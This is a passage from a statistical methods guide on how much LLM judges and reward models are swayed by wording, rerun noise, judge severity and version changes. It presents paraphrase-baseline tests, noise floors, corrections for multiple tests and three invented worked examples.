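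Another common method errs in the opposite direction and overestimates the effect of wording. Researchers call the judge a few times under each wording, calculate the share of each verdict, and treat the spread of these shares as the effect of wording. With few calls, the shares would differ by chance even if the wordings were identical. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show that this inflates the estimate by an amount proportional to the rerun noise and inversely proportional to the number of calls. As a check, they gave copies of the same prompt different labels, so the true wording effect was zero. With two calls each, the uncorrected measure gave an effect of 0.041. Their correction, which never compares a call with itself, gave −0.005.

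The correction can change which judge looks more stable. On one set of items, Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3 (0.025 against 0.019), but after correction it was less sensitive (0.005 against 0.018).

Feng and colleagues also varied the temperature, using 40 items and 48 wordings. When they lowered it from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B, the probability that two identical calls disagreed fell from 0.35 to 0.006. The corrected wording effect rose from 0.011 to 0.054, and it also rose on 320 new items. The uncorrected measure was 0.055 at both temperatures because the fall in rerun noise offset the rise in the wording effect. A low temperature was still better overall, since single verdicts under different wordings agreed 71% of the time instead of 57%. But almost all the remaining disagreement came from systematic effects such as wording and answer order, which averaging over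 reruns can't remove.

### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

Anand measured the item and judge terms on a large scale, with about 350,000 ratings. Nine judges rated 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each, on items from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 and on a new set of items chosen to separate systems well. (The 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each.) The instruction was the same throughout, so the error in a system's average has these parts:

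$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{NJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{NJR}$$

Two quantities follow from it. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in systems' averages that reflects real differences between systems, and the noise floor is the gap that would just reach significance at the 5% level:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{noise floor} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

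With one judge and unlimited items, the coefficient can't rise above σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sj). On MT-Bench this ceiling was 0.60, so adding items could not have raised the coefficient to the 0.8 that researchers usually want. Replacing σ²_sj with σ²_sw gives the ceiling for a single wording.

With one judge and each benchmark's normal number of items, the noise floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand also collected 60 improvements from published papers that used comparable ratings, with a median of 0.28 points. Most of those papers used other benchmarks, which may have lower floors. The 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench can be compared directly with its floor of 0.54 points. All 17 were below it, and their median was 0.17.

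These floors are stricter than some claims require because they include disagreement between judges, which a claim about one named judge can leave out. The panel also included an old judge and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, MT-Bench's ceiling rises to 0.80 and the other three sets' ceilings rise to between 0.83 and 0.93. MT-Bench's own instruction, scale and reference answers separated the systems better than Anand's general instruction did.

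The floors are also too low in two ways. A true gap equal to the floor would reach significance only about half the time, and an 80% chance requires a gap about 1.4 times as large. Anand used only one wording of the instruction, so the floors include no system × wording variance.

When the judges chose between two answers, they disagreed very little about systems, and the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.99, though this test had only 11 systems. Answer order then became the main problem. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and this advantage varied enough between systems that it wouldn't cancel in a comparison unless the judge saw both orders. Even then, the floor was about 10 points for benchmarks of normal size, and 37 of 53 published win-rate improvements were smaller than that.

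Anand found that, for a fixed number of ratings, it was always best to have each judge rate each item once. With 120 ratings per system on MT-Bench, the lowest floor came from 30 items and four judges. A rerun reduces only the last term of the error, while a new item or judge also reduces other terms. Researchers still need some reruns to measure rerun noise, but only on a small subset of items.

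### Severity and version drift

Judges can also differ in severity, or how harshly they grade on average. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Portuguese essays on the 0-to-1,000 scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The judges' average marks spanned 219 points. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlations alone would have shown little difference between the harshest judge and the most lenient.

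Judge severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in marks, and disagreement about particular essays for another 14.3%. Reruns accounted for only 7.8%, even though the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7. Severity cancels when the same judge marks both sides of a comparison, but it can change whether an essay passes. With one harsh judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed even though human markers had passed them.

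Paraphrasing the Portuguese instructions barely changed the order of the judges from lenient to harsh (Kendall's tau of 0.89). On a set of English essays, the order was much less stable (0.56), with roughly one pair of judges in five reversed. A correction for a judge's severity may therefore stop working after the instructions are reworded.

A new version of a judge can score as differently as another judge would. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and the average mark changed by at least 19 points in all five. The largest change was a 133-point drop when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A school that made this switch from one year to the next would have seen an apparent serious decline in its pupils' writing even if the writing had not changed. A team could easily make the same mistake with chatbots by scoring the old model with one version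 of the judge and the new model with the next.

Rescoring both chatbots with the same judge version removes the change in severity, but the choice of version can still affect which chatbot wins. In Ayyagari's test on Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 5 of the 45 chatbot pairs differently.

To detect such changes, Sunkavalli suggests marking a fixed set of essays again with each new version. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift required about 100. If the old version is no longer available, researchers can still estimate the change in severity from its marks for these essays, provided they saved them in time. One of the 12 judges became unavailable in the middle of the study.

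## Testing a difference against the paraphrase baseline

Target edits and paraphrases both nearly always change a score. Yang and colleagues test whether a target edit changes a model's answers more than a paraphrase of similar size does, or in a more consistent direction. They developed the procedure for question-answering models, and it needs only small changes to work with reward scores.

### From three scores to one test

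The first step is to score three versions of each item i: the original (rᵢ), the target edit (rᵢᵀ) and an edit-matched paraphrase (rᵢᴾ). With a reward model, all three responses stay under the same prompt. The next step combines the scores into one number per item, in one of two ways:

$$D_i = r_i^{T} - r_i^{P} \qquad\qquad U_i = |r_i^{T} - r_i| - |r_i^{P} - r_i|$$

D, the signed difference, is positive when the target edit scores higher than the paraphrase, and the original's score cancels out of it. U, the unsigned difference, is positive when the target edit moved the score further, up or down, than the paraphrase did. In the kettle example, the blunt answer scored 1.2 and the polite one 1.5. If a paraphrase of the blunt answer scores 0.9, D is 0.6 but U is zero, because both rewrites moved the score by 0.3.

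The last step is a paired t-test, which divides the average over all N items by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the Dᵢ, and the same formula works for U. At the 5% level, t is significant if it is above about 1.65 when testing only for an increase, or beyond ±1.96 when testing for a change in either direction.

Question-answering models give a probability for each possible answer instead of a score. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the change on an item with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

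$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence runs from 0, when the two sets of answer probabilities are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, which a flip rate does not count, gives a divergence of about 0.02. The method subtracts the paraphrase's divergence from the target edit's and runs a one-sided t-test on the differences.

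Yang and colleagues test the difference in flip rates with a bootstrap, because a flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset and gives no item-level differences to put into a t-test. They draw N items at random with replacement, calculate the flip rate for the target edits minus the flip rate for the paraphrases, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference is zero or negative. Each draw takes an item's target edit and its paraphrase together, because drawing them separately would make the result noisier.

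For edits that can go in two directions, they use a regression. Let dᵢ be +1 for making a blunt answer polite and −1 for making a polite answer blunt, and let Δᵢ be the edited text's score minus the paraphrase's. The model is Δᵢ = βdᵢ + εᵢ, where β is the effect of politeness. With equal numbers of edits in each direction, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \tfrac12\big(\bar\Delta_{+} - \bar\Delta_{-}\big)$$

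As with double rewriting, the rewriter's general habits affect both averages equally and drop out, but wording that always accompanies the attribute does not.

| Claim | Question-answering model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The edit moves outputs further than rewording does | t-test on divergences | t-test on U |
| The edit changes more verdicts | Bootstrap on flip rates | Bootstrap on the share of response pairs whose order reverses |
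| The edit pushes outputs one way | Regression on log-odds | t-test on D, or the regression |

The right-hand column is a translation, because Yang and colleagues did not test reward models or any other grader that gives numerical scores. The regression should carry over best, because a reward difference under one prompt is already on the log-odds scale. The unsigned test needs more care. A divergence can't exceed 1, but a raw score can move by any amount, so a few extreme items could dominate the average. It makes sense to repeat the test on ranks to see whether the conclusion holds.

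*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) makes a signed comparison of the numerical scores that AI reviewers give research papers. The same model writes a positive and a negative version of each manuscript along one rhetorical dimension. Comparing the two versions' scores separates the direction of the effect from the change in score that any rewriting causes.

### Most edits did no more than a paraphrase

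The flip rates of 14.9% for gender swaps and 14.1% for paraphrases on medical exam questions come from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. The one-sided p-value for the difference is 0.27. Yang and colleagues also tested a version with 70 billion parameters, which changed its answers less often but had a larger gap, with flip rates of 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases (p = 0.038). The divergence test gave p = 0.016. These are two of four tests on the same questions, and neither would pass a strict correction for running four. Even so, this experiment does not show that gender swaps are no different from paraphrases in general.

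The main experiment reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence clinicians. Yang and colleagues edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain, and making the patient sound more expressive. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three triage questions about each version. With five measures of change, this gave 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline.

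Only five differences were significant after correction. All five involve expressive language on the smaller model, and they reflect two effects, because several measures picked up the same changes. One effect was on whether the patient could manage at home, where expressive language changed answers 17 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The other was on whether the patient needed a visit. Neither gender edit differed significantly from paraphrasing on any question, for either model.

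Compared with reruns, 14 of 24 effects stood out, but only two of those survived the paraphrase baseline. For each case in the rerun comparison, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to the original text and ten to the edited text, then shuffled the 20 answers to see how large a divergence chance alone would produce. On the manage-at-home question, the gender swap caused nearly the same divergence in both models (about 0.02), but it was significant only for the larger one, whose reruns varied less than half as much. The same change therefore looks more significant in a steadier model, which is why reruns are such a lenient baseline for reward models.

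Yang and colleagues also repeated Q-Pain, a study of racial bias in pain treatment, with GPT-2 Large. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant after correction, and for four of those five, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent bias is general sensitivity to wording. That may be right, but two significant effects aren't necessarily equal, so the test has to be on the difference between them. If changing the group lowered a score by 0.5 and paraphrasing lowered it by 0.2, both effects could be significant, and the group would still matter beyond the change in wording.

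### Can the test find a real effect?

A procedure that rejects nearly everything might be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked this with a positive control, an edit that should have a large effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer on 87% of descriptions and the larger one on 96%, compared with about 3% and 0% for paraphrases. The difference was significant on all five measures.

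The negative control made the patient a year older and kept the question the same. On the smaller model, one of the five measures was barely significant (p = 0.046), which is unsurprising when each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Both controls are extreme cases, so they provide little information about the moderate effects that researchers usually look for. Yang and colleagues partly filled this gap with a simulation. They took the models' real log-odds for "yes", added random noise to imitate paraphrasing, and added extra noise of a known size to imitate the target edit. With no extra noise, the tests gave false positives 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%. On the question about visits, the divergence tests detected a moderate amount of extra noise almost every time, while the flip rate hardly did better than chance.

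The flip rate did poorly partly because the simulated models drew each answer at random from its probability, which adds noise that the divergence tests don't have. The simulated edit also moved log-odds up as often as down, so the results measure the power to detect extra movement, but not a shift in one direction.

### When signed and unsigned tests disagree

In the earlier politeness example, a signed test found an effect that an unsigned test missed, and a short calculation shows how much harder the unsigned test's task is. Suppose the target edit adds β to every score, and wording noise e is bell-shaped with standard deviation s. A signed test looks for an average of β. An unsigned test looks for the extra distance that β adds to changes that are already large, which for small β is about

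$$E|\beta + e| - E|e| \approx \frac{\beta^2}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Halving the effect therefore quarters the extra distance that the unsigned test has to detect. With β = 0.3 and s = 1, that distance is only 0.036. If the noise in the edit and the paraphrase is independent, a signed two-sided test needs about 175 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, while an unsigned test needs about 4,700.

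The biographies of professors and nurses show the same contrast in real data. Yang and colleagues used 4,472 biographies, half swapped from male to female and half from female to male. In their regression, the estimated effect of a swap to female on the log-odds of "professor" was −0.52 for Qwen3-8B and −0.49 for Qwen3-32B, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. If the log-odds were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 17, a downward shift of 0.5 could change the answer on only about 1.2% of biographies, because the rest are too far from the boundary.

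With thousands of biographies, even an excess of 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in flips was significant. On a smaller set of 1,724, the excess for Qwen3-8B was 0.3 points and not significant (p = 0.093), while the regression still gave −0.55 with an extremely small p-value. The effect was about the same size in both sets, but counting flips records only which answer won, which discarded most of the evidence for the effect.

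*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows again that a verdict can stay the same while the score behind it changes a lot. Its judges and a separate classifier had to find the step at which a task went wrong. Paraphrasing that step reduced the classifier's margin by 1.55 on average, from 3.67, yet the classifier still picked the right step in 273 of 285 records. Given the same paraphrases, GPT-4.1 changed its choice of step in 44 records. Twelve of its answers went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 1.4 points, well within chance. A signed test on accuracy would find no significant difference, although 15% of the verdicts had changed.

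The conclusion drawn from DiscrimEval may have depended on the choice of an unsigned test. The benchmark has 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no recommendation, and it varies the person's gender, race or age. Yang and colleagues compared 14 profiles with a white, 60-year-old man. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and other profiles also had sizeable effects. None of the 14 differences was significant against the paraphrase baseline after correction.

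However, all of these tests were unsigned, so they ignored the direction of the shifts. With 70 scenarios, an average shift of 1.00 is at least two standard errors from zero unless the individual shifts have a standard deviation above about 4.2. A signed test could easily have found a consistent effect. Yang and colleagues say the regression fits less naturally here because every profile is compared with one reference, but they ran it on Q-Pain, where white patients were also the only reference. The result of 0 out of 14 is good evidence that these profiles don't move answers much further than paraphrases do, but weak evidence that they don't push answers in one direction.

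A one-sided test can miss a difference in the other direction, as the Q-Pain regressions show. For GPT-2 Large, changing a white patient to a Black one gave a coefficient of +0.117 against the paraphrase baseline, with p = 0.999. The p-value is so high because Yang and colleagues tested only for *lower* odds of treatment. A test for higher odds would have given a p-value of about 0.001, apparently strong evidence that the model favours Black patients.

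More likely, the paraphrases lowered the odds of treatment. A language model wrote the paraphrases but a template made the demographic swaps, so any average shift from the language model affected only the paraphrases. All the swaps also went in the same direction, so the shift couldn't cancel out as it does in the biographies. Against a baseline with an added sentence, the coefficient was only +0.034. A signed comparison with paraphrases is fair if the same rewriter made the target edits. If a template made them, comparing the edits with the originals and separately checking how far the paraphrases shift the average is better. Two-sided tests are also safer unless an effect in the other direction would be irrelevant.

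### What counts as one observation

The t-test assumes that the N items are independent. This fails when one item contributes several rows, for example because a judge saw it in both orders or it has five paraphrases. The simplest fix is to average each item's rows and run the test on the averages. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* does this with all the rewrites of a paper.

Items can also come in groups. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Rewording the instruction lowered one policy's success rate by 38.0 percentage points over 250 simulated episodes. Treating each episode as independent gives a 95% interval of 31.2 to 44.8 points for the loss. But the episodes cover only ten tasks, and rewording lowered success on some tasks far more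 than on others. When Li and colleagues resampled whole tasks, the interval widened to 21.6 to 53.2 points.

A loss that large is clear whichever way the interval is computed, but one smaller effect is not. Letting the policy choose the paraphrase it was most confident in raised its success rate by 10.0 points over using one paraphrase. Treating episodes as independent gives an interval of 3.2 to 16.8 points, but resampling tasks gives −1.6 to 22.0, which includes zero, so the gain might not hold on other tasks.

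Grouping doesn't always matter this much. Bellibatlu and colleagues' 250 relevance items come from only 50 topics, but resampling topics instead of items barely changed the interval. Since it's hard to know in advance whether grouping will matter, researchers should record where each item came from and calculate both intervals.

Judges from the same company may also not be independent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their judges by company, the standard errors grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, which reduces precision as much as discarding roughly half of the judges or more. With only six to eight companies per task, the usual cut-off of 1.96 is also too low, so they used the t distribution for small samples.

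### Many tests and very small effects

At the 5% level, 120 tests of edits that have no effect would give about six significant results by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it in groups of 12, so each MedPerturb test had to reach p < 0.0042. The stricter threshold makes each test less sensitive, so an effect has to be about 40% larger to have the same chance of passing as it would in a single one-sided test.

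Holm's method protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni's correction does, and is less likely to miss real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. For the four judging tasks of Bellibatlu and colleagues, the uncorrected p-values against their threshold of 0.02 are about 0.001, 0.008, 0.04 and 0.11. Multiplied by four, three and two, the first three become 0.004, 0.024 and 0.08, so at the 0.05 significance level coherence and factuality count as sensitive to wording and preference does not. Preference would also count if it had been the only test planned.

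They use the Benjamini-Hochberg method when exploring many results at once, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With that limit set at 10%, 68 of their 87 usable combinations of judge and task were significant, so around seven of the 68 could be false positives.

Correction doesn't help with effects that are real but trivial, such as the 0.7-point excess of flips in the biographies. For these, researchers can declare the smallest effect of interest before they see any scores, then test whether the effect is larger than that instead of larger than zero. For a reward model, they can choose this threshold using the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Someone who considers anything below 55% unimportant would test against 0.2, provided that the model's margins match how often it is right.

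### What a null result can rule out

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided paired test of reward scores at the 5% level, it is

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{N}} = 2.8\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt N}$$

where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.4, then 400 responses are enough to detect an effect of about 0.2. A pilot study of perhaps 50 responses can provide a rough estimate of s_D.

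For success or failure on the same items, only the items with different outcomes count. If they make up a share ψ of the total, s_D is about √ψ. Li and colleagues ran the same robot controller twice on 500 episodes, and the outcome differed on 21 of them, or 4.2%. The smallest difference they could detect is then

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.042}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 percentage points. On the easiest of their comparisons, the controller already succeeded in about 97% of episodes, so even a perfect replacement would have been barely detectable. Finding no improvement there says almost nothing about whether the alternatives work.

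The 4.2% is also a best case because it comes from rerunning an unchanged controller. A new controller that changes many outcomes in both directions makes the comparison noisier. In another experiment, 28% of 250 paired episodes changed outcome, and the same formula gives a minimum of 9.4 points.

A different problem arises when very few outcomes change. A software error made Li and colleagues run one baseline twice under different names. The second run scored 0.8 points higher, with a bootstrap interval of 0.2 to 1.6, which excludes zero even though the controllers were identical. These numbers are consistent with only four episodes changing, all in the same direction. McNemar's exact test, which treats each changed outcome as a coin toss, gives p = 0.125 for four out of four. The test is more reliable than the bootstrap for flip rates with only a handful of changes.

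To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, then test both whether the effect is below its upper limit and whether it is above its lower limit. They can do this by checking that the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin.

We can calculate a rough interval for the medical exam questions from the published figures. For the smaller model, a difference of 0.8 points with a one-sided p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, if the bootstrap results are roughly bell-shaped. The 90% interval runs from −1.3 to 2.9. If an extra two flips per hundred questions would matter, the experiment hasn't ruled them out. For the larger model, the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.1 to 2.7. Only the larger model's result is "significant", but its interval lies inside the smaller model's, so there is no good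 evidence that the two models differ.

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the minimum detectable effect for each of the 87 combinations of judge and task. In 36 of them, the observed effect was smaller than the design could reliably detect, so they call these results uninformative rather than null. Their withdrawn first version used three judges from one company and reported that rewording made no practical difference on factuality. With 24 judges, they found that rewording clearly made a practical difference on two tasks, including factuality.

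MedPerturb used only 100 patient descriptions per test, so its results also don't rule out moderate effects of gender. In that sample, gender edits did not change answers detectably more than paraphrases of the same size did.

Faulty paraphrases can also raise the baseline enough that an unsigned test misses a real effect. They affect a signed test less, because errors that push scores in both directions add noise without shifting the average.

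Repeating the analysis without the doubtful paraphrases shows how much they affect the result. In the robot study, one of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases had changed the task, although a language model had approved all of them. The researcher made these judgments without seeing which type of rewording each paraphrase used. On one set of tasks, excluding the rejected paraphrases reduced the loss from rewording from 36.8 points to 31.8. Those paraphrases can't explain the remaining loss, though a second annotator might have rejected others.

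## Three worked decisions with numbers

The three cases below are invented. They cover a choice between two responses, a claim about what a reward model penalizes, and a comparison of two models. Only results with a named source come from real studies.

### Case 1: two responses to one prompt

A customer asks how to descale a kettle. One answer recommends vinegar and gets a reward of 1.8, while another recommends citric acid and gets 1.1. Someone concludes that the reward model prefers the vinegar advice. Earlier tests on similar answers showed that paraphrasing an answer changes its score with a standard deviation of 0.6.

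Each score contains wording noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 = 0.85. The 95% band is ±1.96 × 0.85 = ±1.66, and the gap of 0.7 is well inside it. Exceeding 0.6 isn't enough to show that the gap is real, because 0.6 measures the noise in only one score, and even a single score strays by more than one standard deviation about a third of the time.

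The team can narrow the band by scoring n wordings of each answer and comparing the averages:

$$\text{band} = t \times 0.6\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With several wordings, the team estimates the 0.6 from the new scores, so the multiplier t comes from the t distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom and is larger than 1.96. The table assumes the estimate is again 0.6.

| Wordings of each answer | Standard error of the gap | Multiplier | 95% band |
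|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.96 | ±1.66 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 2.23 | ±0.77 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 2.14 | ±0.64 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 2.02 | ±0.38 |

If the gap is still 0.7 after six wordings of each, it remains unresolved, though only just. With the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96, the band would have been ±0.68 and the gap would have exceeded it, so the result depends on the choice of distribution.

Eight wordings of each answer would be enough to call the gap real if it stayed at 0.7, but it may not. The first gap came from one wording of each answer, and the average over new wordings could easily be close to zero or above 1.5. The team needs about 13 wordings of each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.7. It should choose the number in advance, because adding wordings until the gap passes the test produces too many false differences.

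A common mistake here is to compare an average with the noise of a single score. Suppose the team scores 20 wordings of each answer, finds an average gap of 0.7, and compares it with ±1.66. It would call the gap unresolved, even though 0.7 is outside the correct band of ±0.38. The opposite mistake is to apply the ±0.38 band, calculated for 20 wordings, to the next pair of answers when each has only one wording.

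Even though the comparison is unresolved, if the team has to send one answer now and knows nothing else about them, it can reasonably pick the vinegar answer, which has roughly an 80% chance of having the higher average score across wordings. That chance isn't high enough to justify telling anyone that the model scores vinegar higher.

### Case 2: does hedging lower the reward?

A researcher suspects that a reward model penalises hedging. A language model adds phrases such as "probably" and "as far as I know" to 200 responses, each to a different prompt. It also writes an edit-matched paraphrase of each original response without adding hedges.

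| Comparison | Mean change | Standard deviation | Standard error | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged − original | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.064 | −3.1 | −0.32 to −0.08 |
| Paraphrase − original | −0.15 | 0.9 | 0.064 | −2.4 | −0.27 to −0.03 |
| Hedged − paraphrase | −0.05 | 1.1 | 0.078 | −0.6 | −0.20 to 0.10 |

Each standard error is the standard deviation divided by √200 (about 14.1). Paraphrasing without hedging lowers the reward by 0.15 points, so on the best estimate, rewriting accounts for three quarters of the 0.20-point drop in the first row. The remaining 0.05 is well within the noise. Without the paraphrase baseline, the first row would look like solid evidence that hedging lowers the reward by 0.20 points.

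Flip rates showed a similar pattern when Yang and colleagues edited text to make patients sound uncertain. On one triage question, this edit changed the smaller model's answers 12 percentage points more often than an added sentence did, but no more often than a matched paraphrase.

The results no longer support the claim about hedging, but the researcher hasn't shown that hedging is harmless. The last interval extends to −0.20, so hedging itself could still account for a drop as large as the original one. If the true extra drop were 0.20, this design would detect it only about 73% of the time. Detecting an extra drop of 0.05 with 80% probability would take about 3,800 prompts.

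If the researcher decided beforehand that effects smaller than 0.2 in either direction don't matter, they can conclude from an equivalence test that the effect of hedging is too small to matter. The 90% interval for the paired difference is −0.18 to 0.08, which lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. With a stricter limit of 0.1, the test would be inconclusive.

The conclusion also depends on the same language model having written both the hedges and the paraphrases. If a fixed template had inserted "probably" instead, comparing with the originals would be better. The −0.20 would then be the effect of inserting that word, and the researcher would need to try other hedges before attributing the drop to hedging in general.

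People sometimes count wording noise twice. The standard deviation of 1.1 already includes the wording noise of both rewrites on every item, so adding the paraphrases' spread again inflates it to √(1.1² + 0.9²) = 1.42 and gives a standard error of 0.10. In this case z only moves from −0.6 to −0.5. But if the paraphrases had lowered the score by 0.02, leaving a paired difference of −0.18, the correct z would be −2.3, which is significant, while double counting would give −1.8 and hide the effect.

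### Case 3: is model A better than model B?

An LLM judge rates two models' answers to 200 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Model A's average is 0.30 higher, and the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 1.6. The standard error is 1.6/√200 = 0.113, so z is 2.7 and the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.52.

This calculation uses the difference on each question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Models tend to score low on the same questions, and subtracting question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty. If each model's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, treating the two sets of ratings as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.15 and a z of only 2.0.

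So far the team has used one instruction. It now has the judge rate the same answers under four rewordings as well, all written in advance:

| Instruction | Gap (A − B) | Distance from the mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.0144 |
| Rewording 1 | 0.05 | −0.13 | 0.0169 |
| Rewording 2 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.0576 |
| Rewording 3 | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.0676 |
| Rewording 4 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
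| Mean or sum | 0.18 | 0 | 0.1574 |

The standard deviation of the five gaps is √(0.1574/4) = 0.198, and the standard error of their mean is 0.198/√5 = 0.089. With five values, the multiplier is 2.78, which gives ±0.25 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.43. Model A is ahead under the original instruction, but the team hasn't shown that it is ahead under equivalent instructions in general.

Psychologists call the underlying error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, gives people a language task, and gets significantly higher results for the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the reverse. Both results may be correct for the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. According to *The Importance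 of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), the field has since moved to mixed-effects models, which treat the chosen words as a sample and widen the uncertainty accordingly. The interval across five instructions is a simple version of the same remedy.

Yorke's data contain a real reversal of this kind. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under eight sets of instructions, with 50 points meaning a tie. GPT-4.1 mini scored between 53.0 and 53.9 in the four set-ups where the judge reasoned before its verdict, but between 49.4 and 49.9, marginally behind o3-mini, in the four where the judge gave only a verdict. These set-ups differ by more than wording, so they would make a poor paraphrase baseline. Still, the individual gaps are worth checking as well as the mean, because an average over all eight would hide that nearly all the variation comes from whether the judge reasoned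 first.

### Buying more ratings for case 3

Adding questions would give the team a more precise estimate of the gap under the original instruction, but not of the gap across instructions. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.036. If the gap stays at 0.30, z rises to 8.4 and the interval narrows to between 0.23 and 0.37. That interval excludes 0.18, the best estimate across instructions.

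In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, with 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals of this kind contained the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time.

The same 4,000 ratings would cover ten instructions on the original 200 questions. If the mean and spread of the gaps stayed the same, the interval would be 0.04 to 0.32 and model A's lead would hold across instructions, though eight instructions would be just enough to keep the interval above zero.

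Adding more instruction wordings isn't always the best way to reduce noise. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the wording of the judge's instruction contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of judges contributed 43.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test without a judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions. A small pilot with a few levels of each factor can show which factor needs more samples. In case 3, the five gaps serve as that pilot, and they show that wording matters, at least for this judge.

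Every instruction should use the same questions. If the team had given each instruction its own 40 questions, the choice of questions alone would have given each gap a standard error of 1.6/√40 = 0.25, more than the observed spread of 0.20. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any of their instructions is the most stable, because each pair of instructions has its own set of items.

Dropping the inconvenient rewording 3 wouldn't support the claim either. The mean rises to 0.245, but with four values the multiplier is 3.18 and the interval still just includes zero (−0.003 to 0.49). Reporting only the most favourable wording is worse, because picking the best of K noisy results inflates the estimate. Messing gives the expected inflation as the average maximum of K standard normal values times the standard deviation of the noise. For five instructions, that is 1.16 × 0.198 = 0.23, which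 is more than the whole average gap.

### What the interval in case 3 leaves out

The interval from −0.07 to 0.43 allows for other instructions but keeps the 200 questions fixed. A result that is clear on a fixed set of questions may not hold for new ones. For example, when Feng and colleagues compared how sensitive Qwen3.6 and Gemma-3 are to wording, the corrected difference was −0.0125. The interval was −0.021 to −0.004 with items and instructions fixed, but −0.026 to 0.0005 when they allowed the items to vary, which includes zero.

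To allow for new questions in case 3, the team has to add the variance from the questions. Adding the two squared standard errors, 0.113² and 0.089², would double-count rerun noise and the system × item × wording effect, because both include them. Suppose that these two sources make up half of the variance across questions (0.113²). The correct standard error is then √(0.0064 + 0.0079) = 0.12, whereas adding the squared errors in full gives 0.14. The mean gap of 0.18 is unresolved either way, but with a gap of 0.27 the choice could determine whether it is resolved.

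Some of the spread among the five gaps may also be rerun noise, a risk that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out for any study with a single sample per prompt. This doesn't change the verdict on model A, because both kinds of noise make its lead uncertain. But the team would need to rerun each instruction before claiming that this judge is unusually sensitive to wording.

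### What to report

Readers should be able to redo the calculations above from the published numbers. The list below overlaps with Ayyagari's protocol, which also calls for at least five reruns and the full table of scores from each run.

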